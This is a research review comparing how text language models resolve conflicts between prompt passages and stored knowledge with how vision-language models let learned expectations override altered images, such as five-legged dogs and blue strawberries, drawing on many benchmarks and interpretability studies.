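# Visual language priors and context-versus-memory conflicts in text models: how far the parallel holds

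## The two conflicts and how models take in text and images

A language model can answer a question from two sources. One is its parametric knowledge, or memory, which is what it learned in training and stores in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The other is its context, everything in the prompt. Usually the two agree, and nobody can tell which one produced the answer. They conflict when the prompt contains the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is located in Tokyo", an example from *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* by Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), followed by a question about where the tower is. Some models answer Tokyo, while others answer Paris, as they would have without the sentence.

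Vision-language models (VLMs) take images as well as text and reply in text, and they make an error that looks much the same. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five leading models of the time realistic pictures of dogs and other mammals with a fifth leg added, and asked how many legs the animal had. The models counted correctly in 2.5% of cases and usually answered four.

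### Context-memory conflicts and language priors

The Eiffel Tower case is a context-memory conflict because the prompt contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. The name comes from a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, which distinguishes it from two other kinds of conflict. In an inter-context conflict, two pieces of the prompt contradict each other, as when a web search returns two documents with different dates for one event. In an intra-memory conflict, the weights hold inconsistent information, usually because the training data was inconsistent, and the model answers the same question differently when someone rewords it. According to *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), extra context gives users some control over a context-memory conflict but not over an intra-memory conflict.

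According to Xu and colleagues, context-memory conflicts arise in practice mainly because the world has changed since training or because someone has put false information where the model will read it. *Memory vs. Context* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) illustrates the first case with football. A model trained before the summer of 2026 has Argentina stored as world champions, and a prompt that reports Spain's win in the 2026 final ought to override that. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives a model retrieved documents to answer from, exists largely for such cases, and it works only if the model relies on the documents when they conflict with its memory.

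For images, researchers use the term "language prior" to mean a learned expectation, such as "dogs have four legs", that can determine a model's answer about an image regardless of what the image shows. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, took the term from older work on visual question answering. In one of their examples, a picture shows a red banana beside a yellow apple, and models often say yes when asked whether the banana is yellow.

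The word "language" in "visual language priors" implies a larger role for language than anyone has shown. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) replaced the animal's name in its questions with a generic word, such as "animal" for "parrot", and the results hardly changed. So seeing the parrot is enough to trigger the prior, even when the prompt doesn't name it.

The tower and dog examples also differ in whether memory gives a true answer. The passage about Tokyo is false, so a model that answers Paris is still right about the world. A model that answers "four" is wrong, because the question is about the animal in the picture and the picture is the only evidence about it. Whether memory is the wrong source depends on what the user asked, and models also make the opposite mistake of following the input when they should use memory. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026),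 in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed models a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are; the models often answered blue. A text model that repeats a planted falsehood from a web page makes the same kind of mistake.

### How an image enters a language model

How far the resemblance goes depends partly on how the model takes in the image. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each one into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Every later step operates on these numbers, so the model can process an image that has been converted into embeddings of the right length. A typical VLM has components that do this conversion. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such a model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two.

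*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The model divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector. Averaging neighbouring vectors then reduces the grid to 16 by 16, or 256 visual tokens, and a linear projection (one matrix multiplication) converts each token to the length that the language model takes as input. The visual tokens go into the prompt with the words. Each one covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a dog's extra leg may span only a few of them.

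Other models take in images differently. *PaliGemma* (2024) describes a Google model that puts the image tokens in front of the text tokens. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Its successor, Qwen3-VL, compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. It also adds features from three depths of the encoder directly to the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The 12-billion-parameter model in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) has no encoder. It passes raw patches through a single matrix multiplication with 35 million parameters, so its language model has to interpret the image itself. The larger models in that report use an encoder with 550 million parameters.

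How a model is trained matters as much as how images are fed into it. The Qwen team began with a finished language model and at first trained only the connecting part, on about 67 billion tokens, while the encoder and the language model stayed frozen. It then trained all three together. The language model therefore starts multimodal training with a memory acquired from text. Vo and colleagues make the same point about the failures they report. They note that a model can learn from text alone that chickens have two legs and that the American flag has 50 stars, and that a VLM built on that model may inherit these expectations.

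Researchers treat an image as another form of context because the words about Tokyo and the patches of the dog image pass through the same layers, which hold the model's stored knowledge. Lietzow and colleagues call their strawberry setting the "multimodal analogue" of context-memory conflict. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) takes the idea literally and presents the same passage either as text or as a picture of the text.

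Image and text embeddings enter the language model at the same point, but it doesn't necessarily process them the same way. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that in Gemma 3, image tokens can draw on one another in both directions, whereas a word can draw only on what precedes it. The language model has also handled word embeddings since the start of its training. For an image, it has to turn a patch showing fur into a representation of "dog", and Paraselli and colleagues argue that this takes extra layers.

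### How a model recalls a fact

In a language model, each token's vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier positions in the input, while multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers add the result of processing each position separately. Researchers think the MLP layers store much of the model's factual knowledge.

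Paraselli and colleagues summarise the standard two-step account of factual recall, which they credit to earlier work by Kevin Meng, Mor Geva, Bilal Chughtai and their co-authors. When a model is asked where the Eiffel Tower stands, MLP layers in the early and middle part of the network add stored information about the tower, including its location, to the vector at the position of its name. Later, attention heads at the final position, where the model produces its answer, extract from that enriched vector the one attribute needed to answer the question.

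On this account, a contradicting passage could prevail in two ways. It could interfere with the enrichment, so that there is no "Paris" to extract at the tower's token position. Or it could leave the enrichment intact and give the attention heads a competing answer to extract, the word "Tokyo" a few lines earlier. With a photograph, the enrichment can begin only once the model has worked out what the image patches depict.

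The account is based on facts about named things, such as the Eiffel Tower, but "dogs have four legs" is a different kind of knowledge. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats common sense of this kind, such as that wolves howl at the moon, as parametric knowledge like any other. That is a reasonable working assumption, but evidence about named things does not establish it.

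### Ablation, patching and the logit lens

Most claims about which component does what rest on three techniques. One is ablation, in which the researcher switches a component off, often by setting its output to zero, and runs the model again. If the remembered answer disappears, the behaviour depended on that component. But a model with missing parts may produce nonsense, so a careful study checks that the model now gives the answer in the evidence. Paraselli and colleagues, who ablate MLPs five layers at a time, run this check and find few unrelated outputs.

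Activation patching needs two runs. Lietzow and colleagues use the same picture of a blue strawberry in both, but ask what colour this strawberry is in the first run and what colour strawberries usually are in the second. They then copy the output of a single component from the first run into the second. If the answer changes from red to blue, that component carried enough information to determine it. They describe patching as a test of sufficiency and ablation as a test of necessity. A component can pass one test and fail the other. For example, when several components do the same job, removing one may not change the answer, even if patching that component does.

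The logit lens reads a model's vectors without changing them. At the end of the network, a fixed operation converts the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The lens applies the same operation to vectors from earlier layers to show which answer scores highest at each layer. Fouilhé and colleagues used it to compare the scores of a country's capital, as the model remembered it, and a false capital given in the prompt. In every model family they tested, the two scores separated decisively only in the second half of the network. The lens shows when an answer becomes visible in the vectors, and researchers use ablation and patching to find out what put it there.

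### Counting the remembered answers

The basic measurement is the parametric answer rate, the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the remembered answer. Image studies often call it the bias rate. It differs from the error rate because a model can also make mistakes unrelated to memory. Alzahrani and colleagues tested 16 VLMs, including several from 2026, on pictures such as a rabbit with four ears. On average, 49.5% of answers were correct, 39.1% matched the normal count and 11.4% were wrong in some other way. The normal count made up 77% of the errors, which would have been spread over other numbers if the models simply could not count.

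Some studies report the opposite measure, the share of answers that follow the evidence. The two shares need not add up to 100%. Lee, Yoon and Kim, for example, count a model as following the evidence only when three responses in a row do so, which lowers the figure. Rates from different papers are seldom on the same scale, so comparisons within one paper are more useful.

A rate of either kind means little unless the model had stored the fact. Xu and colleagues warn that a conflict exists only relative to what a particular model has stored, so the test items have to match the model. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked who wrote a book, without a contradiction in the prompt, the GPT-2 models and the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the authors. This explains why these smaller models almost never answered from memory when the prompt did contain a contradiction,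 a result that looks like perfect deference to the prompt.

The usual safeguard is a closed-book check, in which the model answers without any passage. Lee, Yoon and Kim ask each question five times and keep it only if all five answers agree. Paraselli and colleagues keep a case only if the model can both identify the person or building and recall the fact about it. This filtering leaves each model with its own set of questions, so a comparison between a small model and a large one uses partly different questions for each.

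The other precondition is that the model can read the evidence. For a short, clear sentence this is seldom in doubt, but for a picture it is the harder half of the problem. *VLind-Bench* sets three preliminary tests, using a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword:

- The model must show, with an ordinary picture of the statue, that it has the torch stored as the normal state of affairs.
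- It must recognise that the altered picture contains the statue and does not contain, say, an umbrella.
- It must accept the sword when a written description accompanies the picture and the prompt tells it to go by the description.

We can attribute a model's errors to the picture alone only if the model passes all three tests. The test with the description is the most useful for comparison with text models, because it is nearly a context-memory conflict in words. A model that fails it rejects anything odd, even in text, so its problem is not specific to images.

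Even so, the perception test covers the statue but not the sword, and the answer depends on the sword. The sanity check by Vo and colleagues has a similar gap. All five of their models scored 100% on unaltered pictures, but the remembered count is correct for those pictures, so a model could pass without counting. *CounterCount* tested its altered pictures on people. Its counts are mostly small, where counting is easiest, and volunteers who saw each altered picture for a few seconds got 97.5% of them right. This rules out unreadable pictures but does not prove that a given model's encoder picked up the extra ear. Only examining the model's internals could settle that.

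### A third conflict, and what a real parallel would require

A disagreement between an image and its caption is different from both failures. If a photograph shows a dog and the text beside it describes a cat, both claims are in the prompt and the model's memory supports neither. Xu and colleagues call this an inter-context conflict. Ortu and colleagues distinguish it from their own subject, and Lee, Yoon and Kim measure it separately. Results about it show whether a model relies more on text or on images, but not whether it relies on memory, so they cannot settle whether the two failures are of the same kind.

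Whether the parallel holds depends on three expectations. First, if the failures have the same internal mechanism, the same kinds of component should carry the memory and the evidence in both, and switching them off should have the same effect. Second, larger models store more facts, which favors memory, but they also read better, which favors the evidence. If the parallel is real, the net effect of size should go in the same direction for passages and pictures. Third, a method that makes a model rely on a document should, suitably adapted, make it rely on a photograph. One of these expectations can hold without the others. For instance, a method that only adjusts the final word probabilities might work in both settings even if the internal mechanisms had nothing in common.

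## Passages rewritten to contradict what a text model knows

Most research on context-memory conflict in text goes back to an experiment in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took questions that a model could answer correctly from a passage, replaced the answer in the passage with a different one, and asked again. One question was whom the United States fought in the First World War. The passage reported the declaration of war on Germany in April 1917, and the model still answered "Germany" after the researchers changed "Germany" to "Taiwan".

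### Swapping the answer inside a passage

A program picked out questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, chose a substitute, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage. In the main experiment, the substitute was a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, and from NewsQA, which asks about news articles. Later researchers reuse the altered Natural Questions under the name NQ-Swap. Longpre and colleagues graded samples by hand and judged 84% of the altered passages fluent, compared with 98% of the originals.

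The model was T5, a Google text model that predates chat assistants. The researchers first fine-tuned it on one of the two datasets, so its memory included both facts from general training and answers from fine-tuning. They then measured a "memorization ratio", p_o / (p_o + p_s), where p_o is the share of cases where the model gives the original answer and p_s is the share where it gives the substitute. The ratio leaves out all other answers, so it can be well above the parametric answer rate.

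T5 kept the original answer in up to 20% of cases after training on Natural Questions and in up to 75% after training on NewsQA. It rarely gave the substitute answer in more than half of cases. Many answers matched neither the original nor the substitute, and nearly half of the 40 that the researchers examined were invented. For instance, given a passage in which "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model translated the phrase as "the oiled bird".

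Much of this memory came from the fine-tuning. The Natural Questions model had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on questions it had trained on, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not come up in training. The passages used in fine-tuning also mattered. If they often lacked the answer, the model learned to ignore passages, and if they always contained it, the model rarely fell back on memory. Because the 2021 percentages come from one kind of system under one kind of training, they are a poor guide to current assistants.

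### Fluent counter-evidence

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that the swaps themselves made models look stubborn. One of their swapped passages reads "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument." The rest of the sentence still describes Washington, and ChatGPT answered Washington.

To build the ConflictQA dataset, researchers first had a model answer each question without any passage and write out the background it remembered. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. One such passage makes Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France, and mentions a government website and a royal palace there. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also dropped any question where a model changed its answer after reading its own background text, since that memory was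 not firm.

When the prompt contained only contradicting passages, ChatGPT chose its remembered answer over the new one in 3.7% of cases on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works. Later work cites a matching figure for the whole study, a 96% rate of following the evidence. The other seven models kept the remembered answer in 1.7% to 15.8% of cases. The range was wider on StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions take several steps of reasoning, from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

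Xie and colleagues also gave the same models swapped-name passages, and the models answered from memory much more often, especially the three closed ones. The passages made a large difference, so the newer models alone cannot explain why the 2021 and 2023 results differ.

It is less clear which property of the fluent passages matters, because they are coherent but also longer than a bare claim, and they restate it in several ways. Fouilhé and colleagues compared a bare false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborates it. The passage raised the share of answers taken from the prompt in all 31 of their models, by a median of 19 percentage points. But in the Pythia models, stating the bare sentence twice brought that share to between 85% and 97%. Repetition may therefore account for part of the apparent effect of coherence.

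Models followed a contradicting passage less often when the prompt also contained a passage supporting their memory. GPT-4 chose the remembered answer in 65.4% of cases with one passage on each side, and in about half of cases when two passages contradicted its memory and only one supported it. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but ChatGPT chose the remembered answer in only 43% of cases with one passage on each side. Passage order also mattered. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, chose the remembered answer in 33.3% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 82.8% when it came last.

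### Three regimes and their tests

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues that results like these seem to clash because researchers have compared three different situations. In Regime 1, the model sees a single document, and the document's quality determines the answer. In Regime 2, a document contradicts the model's own answer, and the strength of the model's memory determines which one it gives. In Regime 3, the task specifies which source to use.

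The tests used 450 PopQA questions, divided into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In Regime 1, the false sentence came before the question. In Regime 2, the model answered first, and the next message presented the false sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed. Regime 3 used 100 of the questions, and the prompt told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the false sentence.

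| Model | Regime 1: sentence alone | Regime 2: after the model's own answer | Regime 3: "only the document" | Regime 3: "own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

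The Regime 1 test supports only part of the claim. How well known a fact was made little difference to four of the models, as the framework predicts, but Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence less often for famous subjects (72.0%) than for obscure ones (94.7%). The test did not vary the quality of the document, so for that part of the claim Jeripity Venkata relies on the contrast between the 2021 and 2023 studies. He reports that seven models in the 2021 study answered from memory 47% of the time, a figure that Longpre and colleagues do not report.

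In Regime 2, fame mattered much more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its answer in 95.3% of cases for obscure subjects and in 71.7% for famous ones. This difference probably reflects memory, because a tendency to stick with an answer already written down would affect obscure and famous subjects alike. To hold on to an answer, the model had to have given it itself. When the prompt merely told GPT-5.5 what it had said earlier, the model followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. DeepSeek V3's low figure is harder to interpret, because a quarter of its responses in this test gave neither answer.

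The instruction had the largest effect, between 29 and 94 percentage points depending on the model. The prompt requesting the model's own knowledge also included a warning that the document might contain errors, which may explain part of this effect.

### When the task calls for memory

Benchmarks for retrieval systems usually treat the passage as the right source. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) does this even when the passage is false, as in its title's example of a moon made of marshmallows. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes FaithEval, the benchmark has 4,992 pairs of questions and contexts. In some, the context lacks the answer, and the model should say so. In others, the documents disagree, and the model should report the conflict. In the counterfactual part, the context contradicts common sense or world knowledge, and the model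 should follow the context. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of model errors, reports that models often answer from common knowledge instead on this part.

A model that does so fails FaithEval, but the same behaviour would be right if a user wanted to know what the moon is made of. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) kept the facts fixed and varied the task. It first checked what each model believed. If a model believed that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, one passage would agree. Another would contradict that belief with a plausible cause, the gravity of Mars, and a third would give an implausible one, a dance party.

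The models then had to do one of five things with a passage:

- copy out the sentence that answers the question
- answer from the passage alone
- answer from memory and ignore the passage
- report both views
- answer from two passages, with no instruction about which source to prefer

Conflict made little difference to copying but lowered performance on all the other tasks. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with one that agreed with what it knew. When it had to answer from memory, plausible contradictions did more harm than implausible ones. Its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. Sun and colleagues found that conflict is also a problem for models that grade other models' answers, because a grader's own beliefs can affect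 its verdict on an answer that correctly follows a passage.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Regime 3 test, in which every model followed the document when told to, and GPT-5.5 almost always ignored it when told to use its own knowledge. The materials differ in ways that could explain this. Jeripity Venkata used a single false sentence and warned that it might be wrong. Sun and colleagues used whole passages, and an instruction that works against one false sentence may not work against a well-argued passage. Their questions also had more than one acceptable answer in the original datasets, so the models' beliefs may have been easier to shift.

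### Context that suppresses a correct memory

Text in the prompt can also keep a model from using what it knows when it doesn't contradict that knowledge. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) confirmed that a model knew a fact, then asked a question that depended on it, with other text in the prompt. All six models disregarded their own knowledge in more than 60% of cases involving scientific facts. Jeripity Venkata cites this figure for irrelevant context and three domains of knowledge, but the original figure covers scientific knowledge and isn't specific to irrelevant text.

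They tested irrelevant text separately. Each prompt included one to four documents on the same kind of topic but about a different subject. For example, a question about one person's occupation came with documents about other people's occupations. They told the model to combine the documents with its own knowledge and included "unknown" among the answer choices. On ConflictQA questions that the models could answer without any documents, GPT-4o chose "unknown" in 50.4% of cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 55.1% and Qwen2-7B in 80.6%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason before it answers, chose it in only 6.1%.

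The models still had the knowledge in memory. When Cheng and colleagues told them to write down what they knew before answering, every model chose "unknown" less than 5% of the time.

Even helpful text can have this effect. If a prompt states that a fictional Z-man was born on Earth and asks for the shape of Z-man's planet, the model has to supply the fact that the Earth is round. Cheng and colleagues read 200 responses in which Llama 3.1 70B failed such questions after answering them correctly without the extra information. In 93.5% of these responses, the model relied on the context and the answer options, sometimes responding that it lacked the information. The researchers suspect that the cause is instruction training, which teaches models to answer from either a supplied text or memory but seldom to combine the two.

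Xie and colleagues had seen something similar when they put one irrelevant passage in the prompt. ChatGPT gave its remembered answer in 9.8% of cases and chose "uncertain" in 72%. Whether abstaining is an error depends on the task, and Xie and colleagues regard it as correct when no evidence supports an answer. Llama 2 7B did worse by any standard, taking its answer from the irrelevant text in 92.4% of its responses.

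Suppression of memory can also weaken as more irrelevant text is added. *Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2025) tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with much longer prompts and found that the models went back to relying on memory as the amount of unrelated text grew. They did so even when the text included a passage that contradicted their memory and that they should have used instead.

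### What decides the outcome in text

The task and the wording of the prompt can change how often a model answers from memory more than any other influence researchers have measured. Fouilhé and colleagues put a false capital in the prompt and then varied only how the question was phrased. In question-and-answer form, Qwen3-14B never gave the remembered capital. When the prompt instead ended with an unfinished sentence, "Of course, the capital of" followed by the country's name, the model gave the remembered capital in 95% of cases. Few users write like this, and the researchers fed the models raw text without the usual chat format, so the difference is probably smaller in everyday use. Still, a parametric answer rate measured with one prompt is a poor guide to how the same model will respond to another.

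Researchers often use a fact's fame to estimate how strongly a model remembers it, assuming that the model has seen well-known facts more often in training. Jeripity Venkata compared page views with how often people had edited the subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and only page views predicted whether a model kept its answer. In 17 of the 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, memory prevailed more often for countries with more common names. They found no such pattern in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B, possibly because models trained on so much text store even rare facts firmly. The kind of fact also matters. Averaged over all 31 models, memory prevailed in 58% of cases for official languages and in 7% for company headquarters, though many of the smaller models had never learned the rarer facts. Training after the initial stage made memory prevail less often in Qwen3 but more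 often in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral 3, a family of models from the French company Mistral.

Coherence seems to matter mainly because conflicting details weaken a claim; a long, fluent passage is not necessary if nothing else in the prompt undermines it. In the Regime 1 test, four of the five models followed one plain sentence, with no supporting detail, at least 96% of the time. A swapped-name passage gives the model more text, but some of that text still supports the original answer. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) found that persuasive text also works on matters of opinion. Arguments written by people changed nine models' positions on many of 107 contested issues, though on some issues even one-sided arguments had no effect.

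Common sense is among the hardest knowledge to override. Xie and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which a model had rejected a fluent passage, and many involved common-sense facts. Most of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested kept their common-sense knowledge in over 60% of conflicts when the prompt told them to state it and trust it. They seldom reached that level for scientific or factual knowledge. This complicates the comparison with images, because most text experiments use facts about particular people, places and works, while pictures of five-legged dogs test common sense, which is harder to override in text models.

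## Pictures altered to contradict what a model expects

When researchers alter a picture to change how many parts something has, such as a dog's legs, models often give the number they remember, but they usually go by the picture when an object's colour is changed or the scene is absurd. These results only partly fit the parallel with text models. If text models hold on to common sense more firmly than to other facts, pictures that contradict common sense should have little effect on a model's answers.

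### Counting an extra leg

The five-legged dogs come from VLMBias, a set of 1,392 test pictures by Vo and colleagues. OpenAI's o4-mini suggested 100 well-known animals. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash drew each one from the side and then tried four times to add a leg. The researchers kept only the attempts that clearly showed three legs on a bird or five on a mammal, which left 91 animals. They also used image generators to alter the logos on cars and shoes, and code to produce the flags, boards and other abstract pictures. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The table gives average results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

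| Task | What changed | Pictures | Correct answer | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | one leg added | 273 | 2.12% | 94.14% |
| Logos | points, circles, stripes or curves | 207 | 6.13% | 92.99% |
| Flags | one star or stripe added or removed | 120 | 9.25% | 88.92% |
| Chess pieces | one piece removed or replaced | 144 | 26.25% | 67.92% |
| Game boards | one row or column added or removed | 84 | 2.26% | 93.45% |
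| Optical illusions | lines or circles, in half the pictures | 396 | 50.87% | 49.05% |
| Patterned grids | one cell that breaks the pattern | 168 | 22.44% | 43.45% |

Over all seven tasks, the models averaged 17.05% correct answers and 75.70% expected ones. These averages include two tasks that differ from the rest. Half of the illusion pictures are unaltered, so the well-known answer is correct for them, and the models scored 23.74% on the altered half. The grids don't test memory, because the researchers invented them and the expected answer is the one the neighbouring cells suggest. Without these two tasks, the models average about 9% correct answers and about 87% remembered ones.

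Two later models also scored low overall. Grok-4 averaged 17.71% and GPT-5 averaged 30.72%, though much of GPT-5's gain came from the chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%. It scored 4.76% on the animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) used a different set of altered counting pictures, and GPT-5 was right on 15.1% of them, compared with 93.2% of the originals.

CounterCount, by Alzahrani and colleagues, contains 554 pairs of pictures. For each pair, Google's Nano Banana image generator generated a normal picture and then changed the number of one feature, keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. The researchers checked every pair by hand and regenerated the ones that failed. The pairs cover 17 categories, from birds and bugs to landmarks and currency symbols. Many of the edits are more drastic than adding a leg, such as a giraffe with five heads or a car with six wheels.

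The 16 models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% on the normal pictures and only slightly less on the altered ones, though each human answer was the majority vote of 25 annotators who had passed a trial, so one person would probably do slightly worse. When models completed a sentence instead of choosing among four options, they scored nearly the same, with 90.9% on normal pictures and 46.8% on altered ones.

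Some of these models date from the middle of 2026. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on normal pictures, 96.9%, but only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models did better on the altered pictures, Gemma 4 31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also scored below the best open models. Models newer than those in VLMBias therefore still fail in this way, although the failure is much milder on CounterCount's pictures.

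Models overlooked missing parts far more often than extra ones. They gave the usual count in 64% to 67% of cases when an edit had removed parts, such as one of an animal's four legs, and in 22% to 36% when it had added parts, such as two more tails. A model can detect an extra tail in the picture, but a missing leg leaves nothing to detect, and Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that models fill the gap from memory. When the right answer is zero, the question may also contribute, since asking how many of something there are implies that there are some.

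This asymmetry doesn't explain why VLMBias is so much harder. Every animal in VLMBias has gained a leg, not lost one, and the models still gave the usual count 94% of the time.

### Colours, sizes and absurd scenes

When an object's colour has been changed, models mostly answer from the picture. *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Visual CounterFact dataset, which includes blue strawberries. The researchers started with objects that have a typical colour. They took some from an older survey, keeping those whose colour at least 30% of participants had listed as a key attribute, and the rest from GPT-4o's estimates. They then found a picture of each object on a white background and shifted its hue while keeping the texture and shading, which gave 575 pairs.

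Another 877 pairs tested relative size. The researchers chose two objects whose real sizes differ at least tenfold, such as a fly and a strawberry, and resized them so that the fly was larger. They placed both objects on the same line so that distance could not explain the difference.

The researchers asked about each picture in two ways. The correct answer to "What color is this strawberry?" is the colour in the picture, while the correct answer to "What color are most strawberries?" is the usual colour. The table gives the share of correct answers.

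| Model and attribute | "This", normal picture | "This", altered picture | "Most", normal picture | "Most", altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next, colour | 82.09% | 81.74% | 84.17% | 37.91% |
| Qwen2-VL, colour | 85.22% | 83.65% | 87.13% | 47.48% |
| Janus-Pro, colour | 86.78% | 82.61% | 84.52% | 43.30% |
| LLaVA-Next, size | 89.91% | 82.16% | 89.51% | 32.16% |
| Qwen2-VL, size | 98.18% | 94.01% | 96.64% | 23.15% |

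When the question was about the object in the picture, altering the object's colour lowered the models' accuracy by 0.4 to 4.2 percentage points. Many of the remaining errors were close, such as gold for yellow. The three models have only about seven billion parameters each, but they identified unusual colours far more reliably than much stronger models counted an extra leg.

When asked what colour most strawberries are, the models often gave the altered colour in the picture. They scored well on this question with normal pictures, but they could have read the usual colour from the picture without having it stored. Some of the drop in accuracy with altered pictures could therefore come from colours that a model never knew. That is unlikely to explain the whole drop, since the objects include familiar ones such as strawberries and cherries.

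WHOOPS-AHA!, the dataset by Ortu and colleagues, builds on WHOOPS!, an earlier collection of 500 scenes that defy common sense. For each scene, GPT-4o wrote an unfinished sentence, such as "The wolf is howling at the", along with endings that fit common sense and endings that fit the picture. For each model, the researchers kept only the cases where it gave a commonsense ending the higher score without the picture. This left 436 cases for LLaVA-NeXT and 432 for Gemma 3 12B.

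Once the picture was in the prompt, the commonsense word scored higher in only 27% of cases for LLaVA-NeXT and 24% for Gemma 3, although elsewhere the study reports 18% for Gemma 3. With the picture of a wolf howling at the sun, the probability of "moon" fell from 78% to 17% in LLaVA-NeXT and from 100% to 0.02% in Gemma 3.

These percentages compare two preselected words, so they don't show how often a model would choose either one when writing freely. Even with the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "sun" a probability of only 26%. The selection also favours the picture somewhat, because the researchers chose the commonsense word that scored best without the picture and the competing word that scored best with it. But the shift is too large for the selection alone to explain, and it recurred when Ortu and colleagues had the models complete sentences about the colours in Visual CounterFact.

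The number of a dog's legs and the habits of wolves are both common sense, so the kind of knowledge cannot explain why the counting results differ from the others.

### Wording, surroundings and the difficulty of counting

The wording of the question explains part of the pattern. In Visual CounterFact, replacing "this" with "most" changed which answer was right, and the models adjusted only partly. But "How many legs does this animal have?" refers to the picture as clearly as "What color is this strawberry?" does, and the two questions get opposite results, so something other than the wording must explain that difference.

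Counting questions also seem less sensitive to wording than questions about a passage. The five models in VLMBias scored 16.45% when the question began "How many" and 17.65% when they were told to count. In text, Fouilhé and colleagues rephrased the question and raised one model's share of remembered capitals from zero to 95%. Explicit instructions show a similar contrast. In CounterCount, telling models to count only what they saw raised average accuracy by 4.3 points. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, all five text models followed the document every time when told to use nothing else. The comparison is loose because the models and instructions differ.

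Another explanation is that models more often miss a contradiction when it takes up less of the picture. A new colour covers the whole strawberry, while an extra leg is only a small part of the dog. The logo results in VLMBias fit this explanation, as the models scored 17.57% on shoe logos but 0.44% on car logos, which are smaller relative to the rest of the picture. Size in pixels matters less, since tripling the width and height of the same pictures raised average accuracy only from 15.43% to 18.28%.

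The surroundings seem to matter more. In early trials, o4-mini could count four stripes on an Adidas logo against a plain white background, so Vo and colleagues put the logos on shoes and cars to make the task harder. They later removed or changed the background in all seven tasks. Accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of expected answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Isolating the logo or the legs also makes them easier to find, so the gain doesn't come only from removing cues to the usual answer.

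This resembles the results with altered passages, although the comparison is an inference that no experiment has tested directly. In Xie and colleagues' swapped-name passages, the remaining details still supported the original answer. Similarly, a five-legged dog looks like an ordinary dog apart from the extra leg. By contrast, the strawberry in Visual CounterFact stands alone on a white background, and its new colour covers its whole surface. In this respect it is closer to a false statement that is repeated in a prompt and contradicted by nothing else there, which text models usually follow.

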